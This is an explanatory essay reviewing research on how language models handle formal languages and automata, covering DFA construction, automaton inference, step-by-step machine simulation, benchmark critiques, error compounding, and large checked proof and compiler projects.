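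### One pair of languages in detail

Shelat and colleagues compare two languages over a and b to show that the two sets differ only in novelty. In L1, a standard exercise, the third-to-last symbol must be a. In L2, which is new, the fourth-to-last symbol must be a, and bb must not appear before an a. All three models built the right DFA for L1 and a wrong one for L2.

A DFA for L1 has to track whether each of the last three symbols was an a, which takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. When it reads a new symbol, it drops the oldest of the three. Moving the condition back by one symbol doubles the number of states to 16.

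The rule about bb then changes the count in both directions. It removes some states, because the DFA no longer needs to remember most of the endings that contain bb, and it adds others, because the DFA has to know whether bb has occurred. The smallest DFA for L2 has 17 states:

- 13 states cover the strings that don't contain bb so far.
- Three states cover strings that do contain bb but are legal now or will be after one more b. For example, aabb is legal, and abb becomes legal if another b follows.
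- One dead state covers strings that nothing can make legal, such as bba.

L2 needs about twice as many states as L1, and the paper's size limits make L1 a medium problem and L2 a hard one. Comparing results on the two therefore can't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

The wrong answers fail in different ways. Gemini's DFA accepts aaa, which has no fourth-to-last symbol. Grok's accepts aabba, in which bb comes before an a. GPT-5.1's has 32 states and a dead state but accepts no string shorter than seven symbols, although aaaa is legal. It looks more like an attempt to plan a large machine that went wrong early on than a half-remembered copy of the eight-state solution to L1.

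### Generating languages with Arden's theorem

The researchers wrote 60 of the new problems by hand and generated the other 120 from random machines. For each of these 120, they started with a nondeterministic automaton of five to eight states, where a symbol may lead to several states at once, unlike in a DFA. They then derived a regular expression for the strings it accepts and gave the models only the expression.

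The derivation writes one equation for each state, describing the strings that lead there. In their worked example, the start state has the equation

q₀ = ε + q₀b

where ε is the empty string and + means "or". A string leads to q₀ if it is empty or if it consists of a string that leads to q₀ followed by b. Arden's theorem solves equations of this form. If R = Q + RP, and P doesn't include the empty string, then R = QP\*. Here this gives q₀ = b\*.

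Two more states have the equations q₁ = q₀a + q₁a + q₂a and q₂ = q₁b. Substituting the second into the first gives

q₁ = q₀a + q₁(a + ba)

and the theorem turns this into q₁ = b\*a(a + ba)\*. Continuing in this way for the two accepting states produces the final language:

L3 = b\*a(a + ba)\*bb(a + b)\* + b\*bb\*a(a + b)\*

This expression is unlikely to appear in a textbook, but its language is simple. A string belongs to L3 if it starts with b and contains an a, or starts with a and contains bb. A five-state DFA recognises it.

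L3 therefore tests something different from L2. Its automaton is small, and the hard part is working out what the expression means, so the automaton's size can't explain a model's failure. The model may be relying on familiar expressions, or it may have slipped in a calculation that most people would do on paper.

### Were the new problems harder?

Shelat and colleagues labelled 74 of the 180 new problems (41%) as hard. In the body of the paper, they define a hard regular expression as one whose smallest DFA has at least 13 states. In an appendix, they instead score each expression by its length, nesting and number of operators. The two definitions can give different results, since a long expression may describe a simple language, as L3 does. Under either definition, the new problems were probably much harder on average than published exercises, because exercises such as "ends with ab" or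 "even number of a's" need only two or three states.

Some of the handwritten problems are also ambiguous. In one, a juice company makes a sweet flavour from mango and grape and numbers its syrups from 0 to 4, and the task is to build a DFA that accepts exactly the strings that make up a flavour. The problem doesn't specify whether the order of the syrups matters or whether a syrup may occur twice. A model could choose a reasonable interpretation, build a correct DFA for it and still get no credit.

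A fairer test would compare published and new languages with the same number of states, or reword a published problem in unfamiliar terms without changing its answer. Without such a test, GPT-5.1's drop from 84% to 21% is an upper limit on the effect of familiarity under these conditions.

### Building an automaton without working

The models also had almost no room to write out their work. The "chain of thought" prompt told them to think step by step internally and output only the finished DFA. Shelat and colleagues found that this prompt lowered the scores and concluded that explicit reasoning makes the problem harder, but the prompt didn't allow any explicit reasoning.

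Reasoning models can still produce a hidden chain of thought before they answer, but GPT-5.1 probably didn't. The paper lists the reasoning setting as "not exposed" for all three models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* page, though, developers can set reasoning effort to none, low, medium or high, and the default is none. With that default, the model "does not perform reasoning", according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* page. Shelat and colleagues' published script never changes the setting.

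GPT-5.1 therefore had to write the transitions of q0 before it had worked out what the other states would be for, and it couldn't go back and correct them. The theorems about fixed depth suggest that this is a poor way to use a transformer. Grok, the only one of the three whose name marks it as a reasoning version, did about three times as well as GPT-5.1 on the new problems, but the two models differ in many ways, so this is only suggestive. The obvious experiment is to give GPT-5.1 the same 180 problems with its reasoning effort set to high.

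Gemini's score rose from 29% to 54% when the researchers gave it four different prompts, three of which named a standard method for building a DFA. These prompts also forbade written reasoning. Naming a method may have helped, or Gemini may have gained from having four attempts instead of one.

Most of the errors are slips in following a rule. The expression a\*(a + b)(a + b)\*a describes strings of at least two symbols that end in a. One model took it to mean all strings that end in a, which wrongly includes the string a. Another model correctly described its target as "ends with ab" but then built a DFA for "ends with ba". It's hard to attribute that kind of error to memorisation, since the model had interpreted the expression correctly.

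### Correcting a wrong automaton

When a model got a problem wrong, Shelat and colleagues gave it up to three hints. The first showed strings that its DFA had misclassified, the second pointed out which part of its reasoning was wrong, and the third described the exact error. The table gives the share of each model's wrong answers that the first hint fixed, and the share that no hint fixed.

| Model | Fixed by example strings: easy | Medium | Hard | Never fixed: easy | Medium | Hard |
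|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 10% | 31% | 0% | 38% | 54% |
| Grok 4.1 | 85% | 39% | 53% | 0% | 20% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | 49% | 32% | 0% | 26% | 45% |

The hints can help a model only if it can connect a misclassified string to a fault in its automaton. Grok did this for 53% of its failures on hard problems, which it had presumably never seen. That counts against the view that models can only retrieve solutions.

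The remaining failures are harder to excuse. The paper prints its hints for L3, the language with a five-state DFA. The first hint lists ba, bba and baa as strings the model wrongly rejected, and all three start with b and contain an a. According to the last hint, the model still accepts aabab, which starts with a and doesn't contain bb. So some model apparently still had a five-state machine wrong after two rounds of help, though it had to make each correction without writing out its work.

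### Inferring a random automaton from examples

Another way to avoid familiar problems is to choose a language at random and hide it from the model. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, generated random three-state DFAs over the symbols a, b and c. There are only 78,786 such languages, so training data may include some of them, but random sampling at least doesn't favour the famous ones. They gave a model examples from one DFA, and it had to infer enough about the DFA to answer a question.

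In the transducer task, each symbol is followed by a 1 if the DFA accepts the string so far and a 0 if it doesn't. If the language is the strings with an even number of a's, the model might see

a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a

and should answer 1, because the last a is the sixth. In the experiment, each sequence had 30 symbols, with the last output missing.

Gupta and colleagues compared the models with simple n-gram rules. A 5-gram rule takes the last four items, here 1a0a, and looks for them earlier in the sequence. They occur once, followed by 1, so the rule predicts 1. If it finds no match, it tries a shorter stretch. The rule doesn't use the fact that an automaton produced the sequence. A brute-force program, by contrast, checks all the three-state DFAs, keeps those that fit the sequence, and predicts the next item by a vote among them.

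In the sequence completion task, the model sees 30 strings of ten symbols that the DFA accepts, and a new string of five symbols. It must add one to five symbols to the new string so that the DFA accepts the result. This is harder to work out because the examples show only that the DFA ended in an accepting state, not the steps before that.

| Method | Transducer | Sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
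| Guessing | 68.9% | 53.3% |
| 4-gram rule | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| 6-gram rule | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Brute force | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, not told the source, answer only | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5, not told the source, asked to reason | 83.6% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5, told that the source is a three-state DFA, asked to reason | 96.7% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5, told the same thing as a story about rooms, asked to reason | 96.6% | 87.5% |

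On the transducer task, GPT-5 did worse than the 6-gram rule when it was told nothing about the source, and as well as brute force when it was told what kind of rule to look for. The automata were equally unfamiliar in both conditions, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference. GPT-5 could infer a new automaton from 29 outputs, but without that information it didn't do so, or not reliably. Telling it only that the sequence came from "an unknown but consistent grammar" raised its score to just 85.2%.

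Brute-force search uses the fact that there are three states, so it is fair to compare it with the informed GPT-5. The n-gram rules don't use this fact, so the fair comparison is with the uninformed GPT-5, which they outperformed. A model that treats the sequence as an arbitrary puzzle has endless possible rules to consider, but it could have followed the 6-gram rule and predicted whatever came next the last time the same recent symbols appeared.

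The sequence completion results are much weaker. Brute force scored 100%, so the examples almost always contain enough information to solve the task. Yet telling GPT-5 about the DFA lowered its score, and even its best result was below the 4-gram rule's. A rule that ignored the new string and added a common ending from the examples scored 84.7%.

GPT-5 also scored 21 points higher when the prompt described the DFA as a house with three rooms, in which portals labelled a, b and c lead from room to room and the walls are red or green. This description contains the same information, so a model that reliably applied a method for inferring automata would be much less sensitive to the change in wording. GPT-5 was tested on only 30 automata in each condition, but the gap is too large to be chance.

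### A familiar automaton in disguise

Gupta and colleagues also looked closely at a well-known DFA. It treats a, b and c as 0, 1 and 2, and accepts a string if the sum is divisible by 3. Its three states represent the possible remainders, and only remainder 0 gives the output 1.

After an output of 1, an a gives another 1, and a b or c gives 0. After an output of 0, an a gives another 0, but the result of a b or c depends on whether the remainder was 1 or 2, which the last output doesn't show. In that case, the solver has to go back to the most recent 1 and add up the symbols since then. If the sequence after that 1 is b0b0b, the sum is 3 and the answer is 1.

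Given the description with the three rooms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 93.5% of the easy cases right but only 43.8% of the cases that need adding up, which is worse than flipping a coin. Its written reasoning consisted mostly of short-range rules such as "a changes nothing", and none of its 1,000 answers mentioned a sum or a remainder. The model had certainly seen arithmetic with remainders in training, but this didn't help because it failed to identify the problem as one of that kind.

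An earlier version of the study, *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Reveal Limits of LLMs*, suggested, based on results like these, that models learn individual languages without "a general theory of language". The version with GPT-5 keeps this conclusion. The conclusion fits Claude 3.5's results well and also fits GPT-5's results on sequence completion, but it can't easily explain how GPT-5 matched brute force on random automata that it had to work out from scratch.

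### Inferring larger grammars

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer rules for transforming strings from examples, using only classes of rules simpler than the regular ones. The most advanced models of early 2025 struggled with even the simplest of these classes, which agrees with the sequence completion results.

Feedback also helps language models recover the grammar of a programming language from sample programs, the task in *Black-box Context-free Grammar Inference for Readable & Natural Grammars* (2025). A language model that saw one program and had a single attempt did worst of all the methods. NatGI, a system that calls a language model about 25 to 35 times per language and combines it with feedback, did far better. On the input format of curl, a tool for transferring data, it scored 0.74 out of 1, while Kedavra, another inference tool, scored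 0.14. Kedavra also failed to produce a grammar for C, Lua or MySQL within 24 hours.

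## How long can a language model run a machine without error?

Many of the wrong automata in Shelat and colleagues' study came from mistakes in carrying out a method that the models could describe. Such mistakes matter more when a model runs a machine, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

If a model gets each step wrong with probability p, whatever happened earlier, the chance that it completes n steps without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 37% for 1,000 steps and 0.005% for 10,000. Conversely, if half of all runs are still correct after 50 steps, the formula gives an error rate of about 1.4% per step.

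A model can also reach the right answer despite making errors. On the two-state machine that checks for an even number of b's, a second error cancels the first. If the model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, its final state after 1,000 steps is right about 57% of the time, although only 37% of runs are free of errors. On a machine that only records whether the last a or b was a b, the next a or b overwrites any earlier mistake. Scores therefore depend on whether researchers check every step or only the last.

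Real error rates aren't always constant either. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of equalities between variables and asked whether two of the variables were equal. With 144 variables, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was wrong 0.04% of the time when the shortest chain linking the two had three links, and 0.78% of the time when it had seven. A constant error rate per link would have given about 0.09% at seven links, so the longer chains were probably harder to find, not just longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning was wrong 4.4% of the time with one link, 58% with two and about 85% with three. The right answer is yes whenever a chain exists, so the model apparently tended to answer no unless the list contained the equality itself.

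### A benchmark built on the Chomsky hierarchy

Dong and colleagues tested 12 models on ChomskyBench, their set of 115 tasks. A typical question has several parts, such as how many steps a machine takes on the input abba and which state it ends in. A question counts toward accuracy only if every part is right, while the pass ratio includes credit for each correct part. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 27.8% accuracy and a pass ratio of 56.3%.

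Their results don't show that performance is "strictly stratified by the Chomsky Hierarchy", although they conclude that it is. The table gives accuracy by type of language for four of the models, and the average over all 12. A context-free language is deterministic if a pushdown automaton can recognise it without ever having to choose between moves.

| Model | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Other context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
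|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 28.6% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 6.9% | 19.0% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7% | 20.7% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| Average of 12 models | 22.4% | 13.0% | 15.7% | 10.3% | 10.6% |

The averages show a loose downward trend up the hierarchy, but of the 12 models, only Qwen3-235B does worse at every step. DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the regular languages. GPT-5 did about three times as well on context-sensitive tasks as on deterministic context-free ones, but its percentages correspond to 6 tasks out of 28 and 2 out of 29, a difference that could easily be chance. The column percentages also imply 125 tasks, while the overall averages divide by 115. With 125, o3's accuracy would be 25.6%.

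The hierarchy doesn't rank languages by difficulty, so there was no strong reason to expect a strict order. A model that makes occasional errors is limited mainly by the number of steps.

Some of the questions may also be faulty. The one machine that Dong and colleagues print in full is meant to recognise palindromes of even length. It should mark the first symbol, scan right to the end, mark the matching symbol there and come back. But in state q1, the printed rules give two instructions for reading an a: keep scanning right, or mark the a and turn back. State q2 has the same conflict for b. The question asks for the exact number of steps on abba, but that number depends on which instruction the model follows.

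The printed rules also have no entry for the marks that the machine leaves at the right-hand end. Whichever instructions a model follows, the machine gets stuck or loops forever on abba and never accepts it. The checking program apparently uses the head's previous movement to resolve the conflict, but the question doesn't mention this. A model that followed the rules exactly would therefore get the question wrong, while one that guessed what the researchers meant could get it right. This is only one task, but the researchers' validation procedure might not catch others like it. One team wrote the machines and another wrote the checking programs, so a convention that both teams took for granted would pass validation.

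Dong and colleagues also tested whether more attempts help. DeepSeek V3.1 got 12.5% of the tasks right in one attempt and 17.4% when they took the most common of 32 answers. Counting a task as solved if any of the 32 answers was right gave 39.1%, with each doubling of attempts adding about five points. They estimate that reaching 90% would take over 10,000 attempts per task and a perfect checker to pick out the right answer, but this is guesswork because it extends a straight line far beyond 32 attempts. Turning on the model's reasoning mode gave 13.9%.

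They think the models understand the rules but fail to execute them. Their evidence is that DeepSeek V3.1, acting as a judge, rated the models' wrong answers higher on terminology than on applying transitions. This evidence is weak because the judge could solve only about one in eight of the tasks itself.

### Running a Turing machine one step at a time

Theorists have proved that a transformer with suitable weights can simulate any Turing machine. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Guilherme Lima and his co-authors tested whether commercial models do so in practice. They generated 116 random machines with 2, 4 or 8 states, tapes of 8 to 64 symbols and runs of 8 to 128 steps. Their prompt breaks each step into seven small operations, such as finding the current state and looking up the matching rule. After each step, a program checks the tape the model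 has written and ends the run at the first error.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all got much worse after about 20 steps. Gemini did best, but its accuracy was below 25% from 60 steps onward. Only Gemini and GPT-5.2 completed any run of 128 steps.

The paper's introduction wrongly describes the 25% as the share of individual steps that Gemini got right. Lima and colleagues define accuracy at step 60 as the share of runs with no errors up to that step, counting only machines that take at least 60 steps. If a quarter of runs reach step 60 without error, the model gets each step right about 97.7% of the time. An error rate of about 2.3% per step is still high for such a mechanical task, but each step includes copying out a tape that can reach 64 symbols or more, so the model has many chances to slip.

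The researchers also ran every machine without the conversation history, giving the models only the instructions, the rules and the current tape. A Turing machine's next step depends on nothing else, yet the models did worse. Lima and colleagues suggest that the earlier steps had served as examples of how to do the next one. If so, the models were imitating their own earlier steps as well as applying the rules.

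The comparison between the models is uncertain because Lima and colleagues left nearly every setting at its default, and by default OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1 did not reason before answering. GPT-5.4 wrote about 6,000 tokens per run and Gemini about 37,000, though Gemini's runs also lasted longer.

### Looking up the right rule

*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used simpler machines, with no tape to copy. The states are nouns, the inputs are adjectives, and the prompt lists rules such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk." At each turn the model receives an input and names the new state.

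Samiei and colleagues compared two machines with 80 rules each. One had 40 states and 2 possible inputs, and the other had 2 states and 40 possible inputs. After 50 turns, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time on the machine with 40 states but only about half the time on the machine with 2 states. Qwen3-235B also did much better on the machine with more states. The researchers suggest that the models had little trouble remembering the current state but struggled to find the right rule among 40 that begin with the same words.

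The paper defines its score in two ways, so it is unclear how badly Gemini did on the two-state machine. If a run counts only when every turn so far was right, a score of 50% means an error on about 1.4% of turns. If only the current state has to be right, random guessing would also score 50%.

Smaller models got worse as the conversation went on, even when a turn counted as correct if it followed from the model's own previous answer. Earlier mistakes seem to have made later ones more likely, which the formula (1 − p)ⁿ doesn't account for. When each turn contained two inputs, the model had to work out an intermediate state without writing it down, and performance collapsed. Letting the model reason before answering largely fixed this.

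*TempoBench* shows that models can run a machine well and still be poor at explaining its behaviour. In its revised version, DeepSeek-R1 got 96.0% of steps right when running a machine forwards, and the entire run right 88.0% of the time. The benchmark also tests whether models can identify which inputs were necessary for a given output. Sometimes none were. For example, one machine represents a code-review bot that gives the same output whatever happens once it has reached its review state. On steps where some input did matter, R1 identified the right ones only 32.1% of the time. Models without extended reasoning mostly erred by listing inputs that made no difference. To answer correctly, a model has to consider what the machine would have done with other inputs, which a correct record of one run doesn't show.

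### How much effort changes

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on Petri nets. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add them to others. Suppose place p0 holds two tokens and p1 holds none, and transition t0 takes one token from p0 and adds two to p1. After t0 fires once, p0 holds one token and p1 holds two. After it fires again, p0 is empty and p1 holds four, so t0 can't fire a third time. The net therefore has three reachable states, and getting at least three tokens into p1 takes two firings. Other nets can accumulate tokens forever, so they have infinitely many reachable states.

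The benchmark has 4,800 questions at three levels of difficulty. Some ask for a number, such as how many states the net can reach within three firings or the fewest firings that achieve a goal. Others ask for a yes or no, such as whether the net can get stuck. Guessing scores about 25% overall. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Effort | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard: count the reachable states | Hard: find the fewest firings |
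|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% | 86.2% | 53.2% |
| High | 92.9% | 81.4% | 59.8% | 57.8% | 33.8% |
| Medium | 82.7% | 52.5% | 31.3% | 12.8% | 9.0% |

On the hard questions, the model barely beat guessing at medium effort but was right more than three-quarters of the time at the highest setting. Someone who had tested it only at medium effort could have concluded that it can't reason about Petri nets. Effort doesn't matter this much for every model. Claude Opus 5 scored 71.8% on the hard questions at high effort and 71.7% at extra high.

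With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to chance, and telling it to think step by step in its answer didn't help. It wrote long derivations but often gave intermediate counts without working them out. Writing more steps isn't enough if the model guesses the intermediate results.

Koussios and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify 2,960 wrong answers by their first error. The number that began with misreading or misapplying a rule stayed about the same as effort increased, while errors in searching and drawing conclusions became less common. Koussios and colleagues suggest that extra effort does little for low-level bookkeeping. But they sampled at most three wrong answers for each combination of model, setting and type of question, so the counts don't show how often each kind of error happened. If a model makes half as many bookkeeping errors at a higher setting, a sample of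 three wrong answers may still contain just as many.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in a widely debated paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, that reasoning models fail on problems above a certain size. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum.

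Accuracy eventually fell to almost zero on every puzzle. Near that point the models also began to write less, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Petty and colleagues' models also wrote less when they parsed long strings. Giving the puzzle-solving models an explicit algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

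On the Tower of Hanoi, though, a small, constant error rate would also make accuracy collapse. The table shows the chance of making every move correctly.

| Disks | Moves | 0.1% error per move | 0.5% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | almost 0% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation. The task is to list the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, which are labelled at random so that a model can't recite a known solution. The prompt includes a rule for finding which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move number written in binary. Move 12 is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, roughly along the curve that small random errors would produce. Failure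 to find the method can't explain this, because the prompt supplied it, but other explanations could fit the same curve.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the Tower of Hanoi experiment tested how much a model can write out. In a preliminary test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models were asked to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They almost always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves within 64,000 tokens would have left about two tokens per move.

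That objection is a good reason to ignore results for 15 disks, but it can't explain why models failed at around eight. Shojaee and colleagues replied to it in a revised version of their paper and dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The programs show that the models know the algorithm, which is in many textbooks. Knowing an algorithm and carrying out a thousand steps of it are different abilities, so both results can be right.

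A more serious objection applies to another of the puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the original experiments included such cases. Failing to solve an impossible puzzle isn't a mistake, so those scores should be thrown out.

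The *Comment* also objects to measuring a puzzle's difficulty by its number of moves. The next move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, while finding the shortest way to rearrange stacks of blocks, another of the puzzles, is computationally hard in general. This helps explain why a model might make over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi and fail on a much shorter puzzle. Error compounding can't explain that, since the shorter puzzle has fewer moves to get wrong.

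### A million steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got a much weaker model, gpt-4.1-mini, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The model doesn't reason before answering and scored 63% on Petty and colleagues' parsing test.

Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program passed that position to the next call. It discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong, and repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

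Suppose the model errs with probability p and always gives the same wrong answer when it does, which is the worst case for voting. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer finishes three ahead, and swap every vote. The wrong answer now finishes three ahead, and the new sequence has three more wrong votes and three fewer right ones than the old, so it is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))³. The right answer therefore wins with probability

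(1 − p)³ / ((1 − p)³ + p³)

With an error rate of 0.1%, about what the model achieved, a vote picks the wrong answer about once in a billion steps, so the chance of a perfect run of a million steps is about 99.9%. Without voting, the model would have made around a thousand errors. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of a perfect run drops to about 34%, but requiring a lead of four votes raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

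Voting on whole solutions wouldn't work nearly as well. Two long answers rarely match in every detail, so Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves in each call. This fits the small gain DeepSeek V3.1 got from voting on ChomskyBench, where each vote was on the answer to an entire question.

Voting also depends on the model not repeating the same errors. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times. The error rate didn't rise with the number of disks. A few steps were harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

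The program stored the position, fed it back and counted the votes, while the model only applied a given strategy to one position at a time. This is close to the division of labour in a Turing machine, with the model as the finite controller and the program as the tape. The result therefore shows that the model could apply the rule, but not that it could run the puzzle alone. *LEAD* (2026) also tests this method and examines its main weakness, which is that each call includes only the current position. If a wrong move gets through, nothing in the next prompt reveals it and the run can't recover.

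### A missing rule, a slip or too little effort

An execution error could mean that the model doesn't have the rule, that it has the rule but made a mistake applying it, or that it didn't do enough work. More attempts and more effort help tell these apart.

A model that lacked the rule should make the same mistake every time. gpt-4.1-mini's mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi mostly didn't recur, so they were slips. DeepSeek V3.1 failed all 32 attempts at 61% of the ChomskyBench tasks. Some of those tasks may have been too long for it, but others could involve rules it misunderstood or questions with no clear answer, like the one about palindromes.

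If a model makes errors because it puts in too little effort, making it work harder should fix them. This was largely true of GPT-5.6 Sol on Petri nets and of the models that had to process two inputs at once. Too little effort probably also explains some of the failures on the Apple puzzles, since the models wrote less on the hardest ones, but those results don't show how the models would have done if they had kept going.

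Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker manages on a given occasion. Even when a model's error is only a failure of performance, the pattern of such errors is evidence of how the model runs the machine. An ordinary program that runs a DFA looks up its next state equally well whether the table has two rules per state or forty. The models, by contrast, did worse when many rules looked alike, and worse at Turing machines when they couldn't see their own earlier steps. This suggests that they find a rule partly by its resemblance to the current situation and then apply it, so each step involves something a lot like pattern matching. Samiei and colleagues didn't test this directly. A direct test could keep the two-state machine and reword its forty rules so that they no longer look alike.

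## What do working programs and checked proofs show?

Programming languages are formal languages, and so is Lean, in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Models that lose track of the state when they simulate a machine step by step also produce very large programs and proofs that pass strict automatic checks. How much this shows about understanding depends on what the checks cover and how many attempts failed before one passed.

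### What a compiler and a proof checker verify

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. It first parses the program and checks some other rules, for example that the program declares every variable it uses. It doesn't check that the program does what its author wanted. A function called `average` that returns the largest number in a list will compile, and someone has to run it on examples to notice the mistake.

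A proof checker compares a proof with an exact statement of what it is meant to prove. Here are two short theorems in Lean:

```
theorem one (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
theorem two (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := rfl
```

Both theorems state that adding zero to a natural number leaves it unchanged. Each proof is the word `rfl`, which tells Lean to work out both sides and confirm that they match. Both statements are true, but Lean accepts only the first proof because it defines addition by the second number: n + 0 is n, and n + (m + 1) is (n + m) + 1. The first theorem follows directly from this definition. In 0 + n, the second number is the unknown n, so neither rule applies. Proving the second theorem takes induction: 0 + 0 is 0, and if 0 + n is n, then 0 + (n + 1) is (0 + n) + 1, which is n + 1.

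The rejected line looks almost exactly like the accepted one, so a proof must do more than look right to pass the checker. A model could still have copied a checked proof from its training data, but not if the theorem is new. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". Lean checked the proof. The problem had been open, so there was no earlier proof to imitate.

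### Three large projects

In early 2026, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops Claude, had 16 Claude agents write a compiler for the C programming language without internet access (Carlini, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

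In August, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. The mathematics was therefore known, but the agents had to fill in steps that a proof written for people skips and the proof checker Lean requires.

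Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the third project. Programmers often test a library by fuzzing, which means feeding it random inputs and watching for crashes. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into statements to prove, namely that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. In formal-language terms, the inputs that crash a program form a set of strings, and Claude had to prove that this set contains no string under 64 MB.

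| | C compiler | Fermat's Last Theorem | 123 software libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 lines of Rust | 13 million lines of Lean | about 180 million lines of Rocq, a proof language like Lean |
| Time | two weeks | 11 days | a few weeks |
| What people supplied | tests, tools and parts of the design | the one-line theorem and occasional priorities | existing fuzz tests to turn into statements |
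| Check | test suites and comparison with another compiler | Lean | Rocq |

The compiler cost just under $20,000 in usage fees. The Fermat proof took about six billion tokens of output.

The line counts exaggerate how much mathematics and programming is involved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* quotes Claude's estimate that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of others. The figure of 180 million comes from the Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), which describes a typical program as having 18,000 processor instructions and 600,000 lines of proof. That is over thirty lines per instruction.

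People also contributed more than the table shows. The Fermat agents adapted 106 files from earlier human projects and built on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people had written in Lean. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that his agents used to tell whether they were making progress.

### Is the checker doing the work?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are one of the best uses for language models because "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". The checker rejects a bad proof, and the model must try again. A sceptic can use the same point to question whether the model understands the proof. If the checker catches every error, a finished proof shows that the whole system is reliable, but each attempt could still have been a guess.

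A model that often guesses wrong can still write a long, correct proof if the checker gives feedback often enough. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If the checker judges only complete proofs, the model will need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or roughly 10³⁰. If the checker judges each step as the model writes it, the model will need about 200 attempts at single steps.

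Both of the projects with detailed accounts depended on splitting the work into parts that could be checked separately. Carlini's agents got stuck on Linux because compiling it was one giant task, and all 16 kept fixing the same bug and overwriting each other's work. He fixed this by compiling most of the files with GCC, a standard C compiler, and only the rest with Claude's. If the result failed, the fault lay in that smaller set of files. The Fermat agents also failed at first because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's research group DAPLab (2026) helped to build. It splits a theorem into a tree of smaller statements, and the final proof used 29,511 of them, each of which Lean could check separately.

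But a model that guessed blindly wouldn't be right half the time. A line of Lean might take 20 tokens, each chosen from tens of thousands, so almost every possible line is wrong. The checker can make the system reliable only if the model already guesses fairly well.

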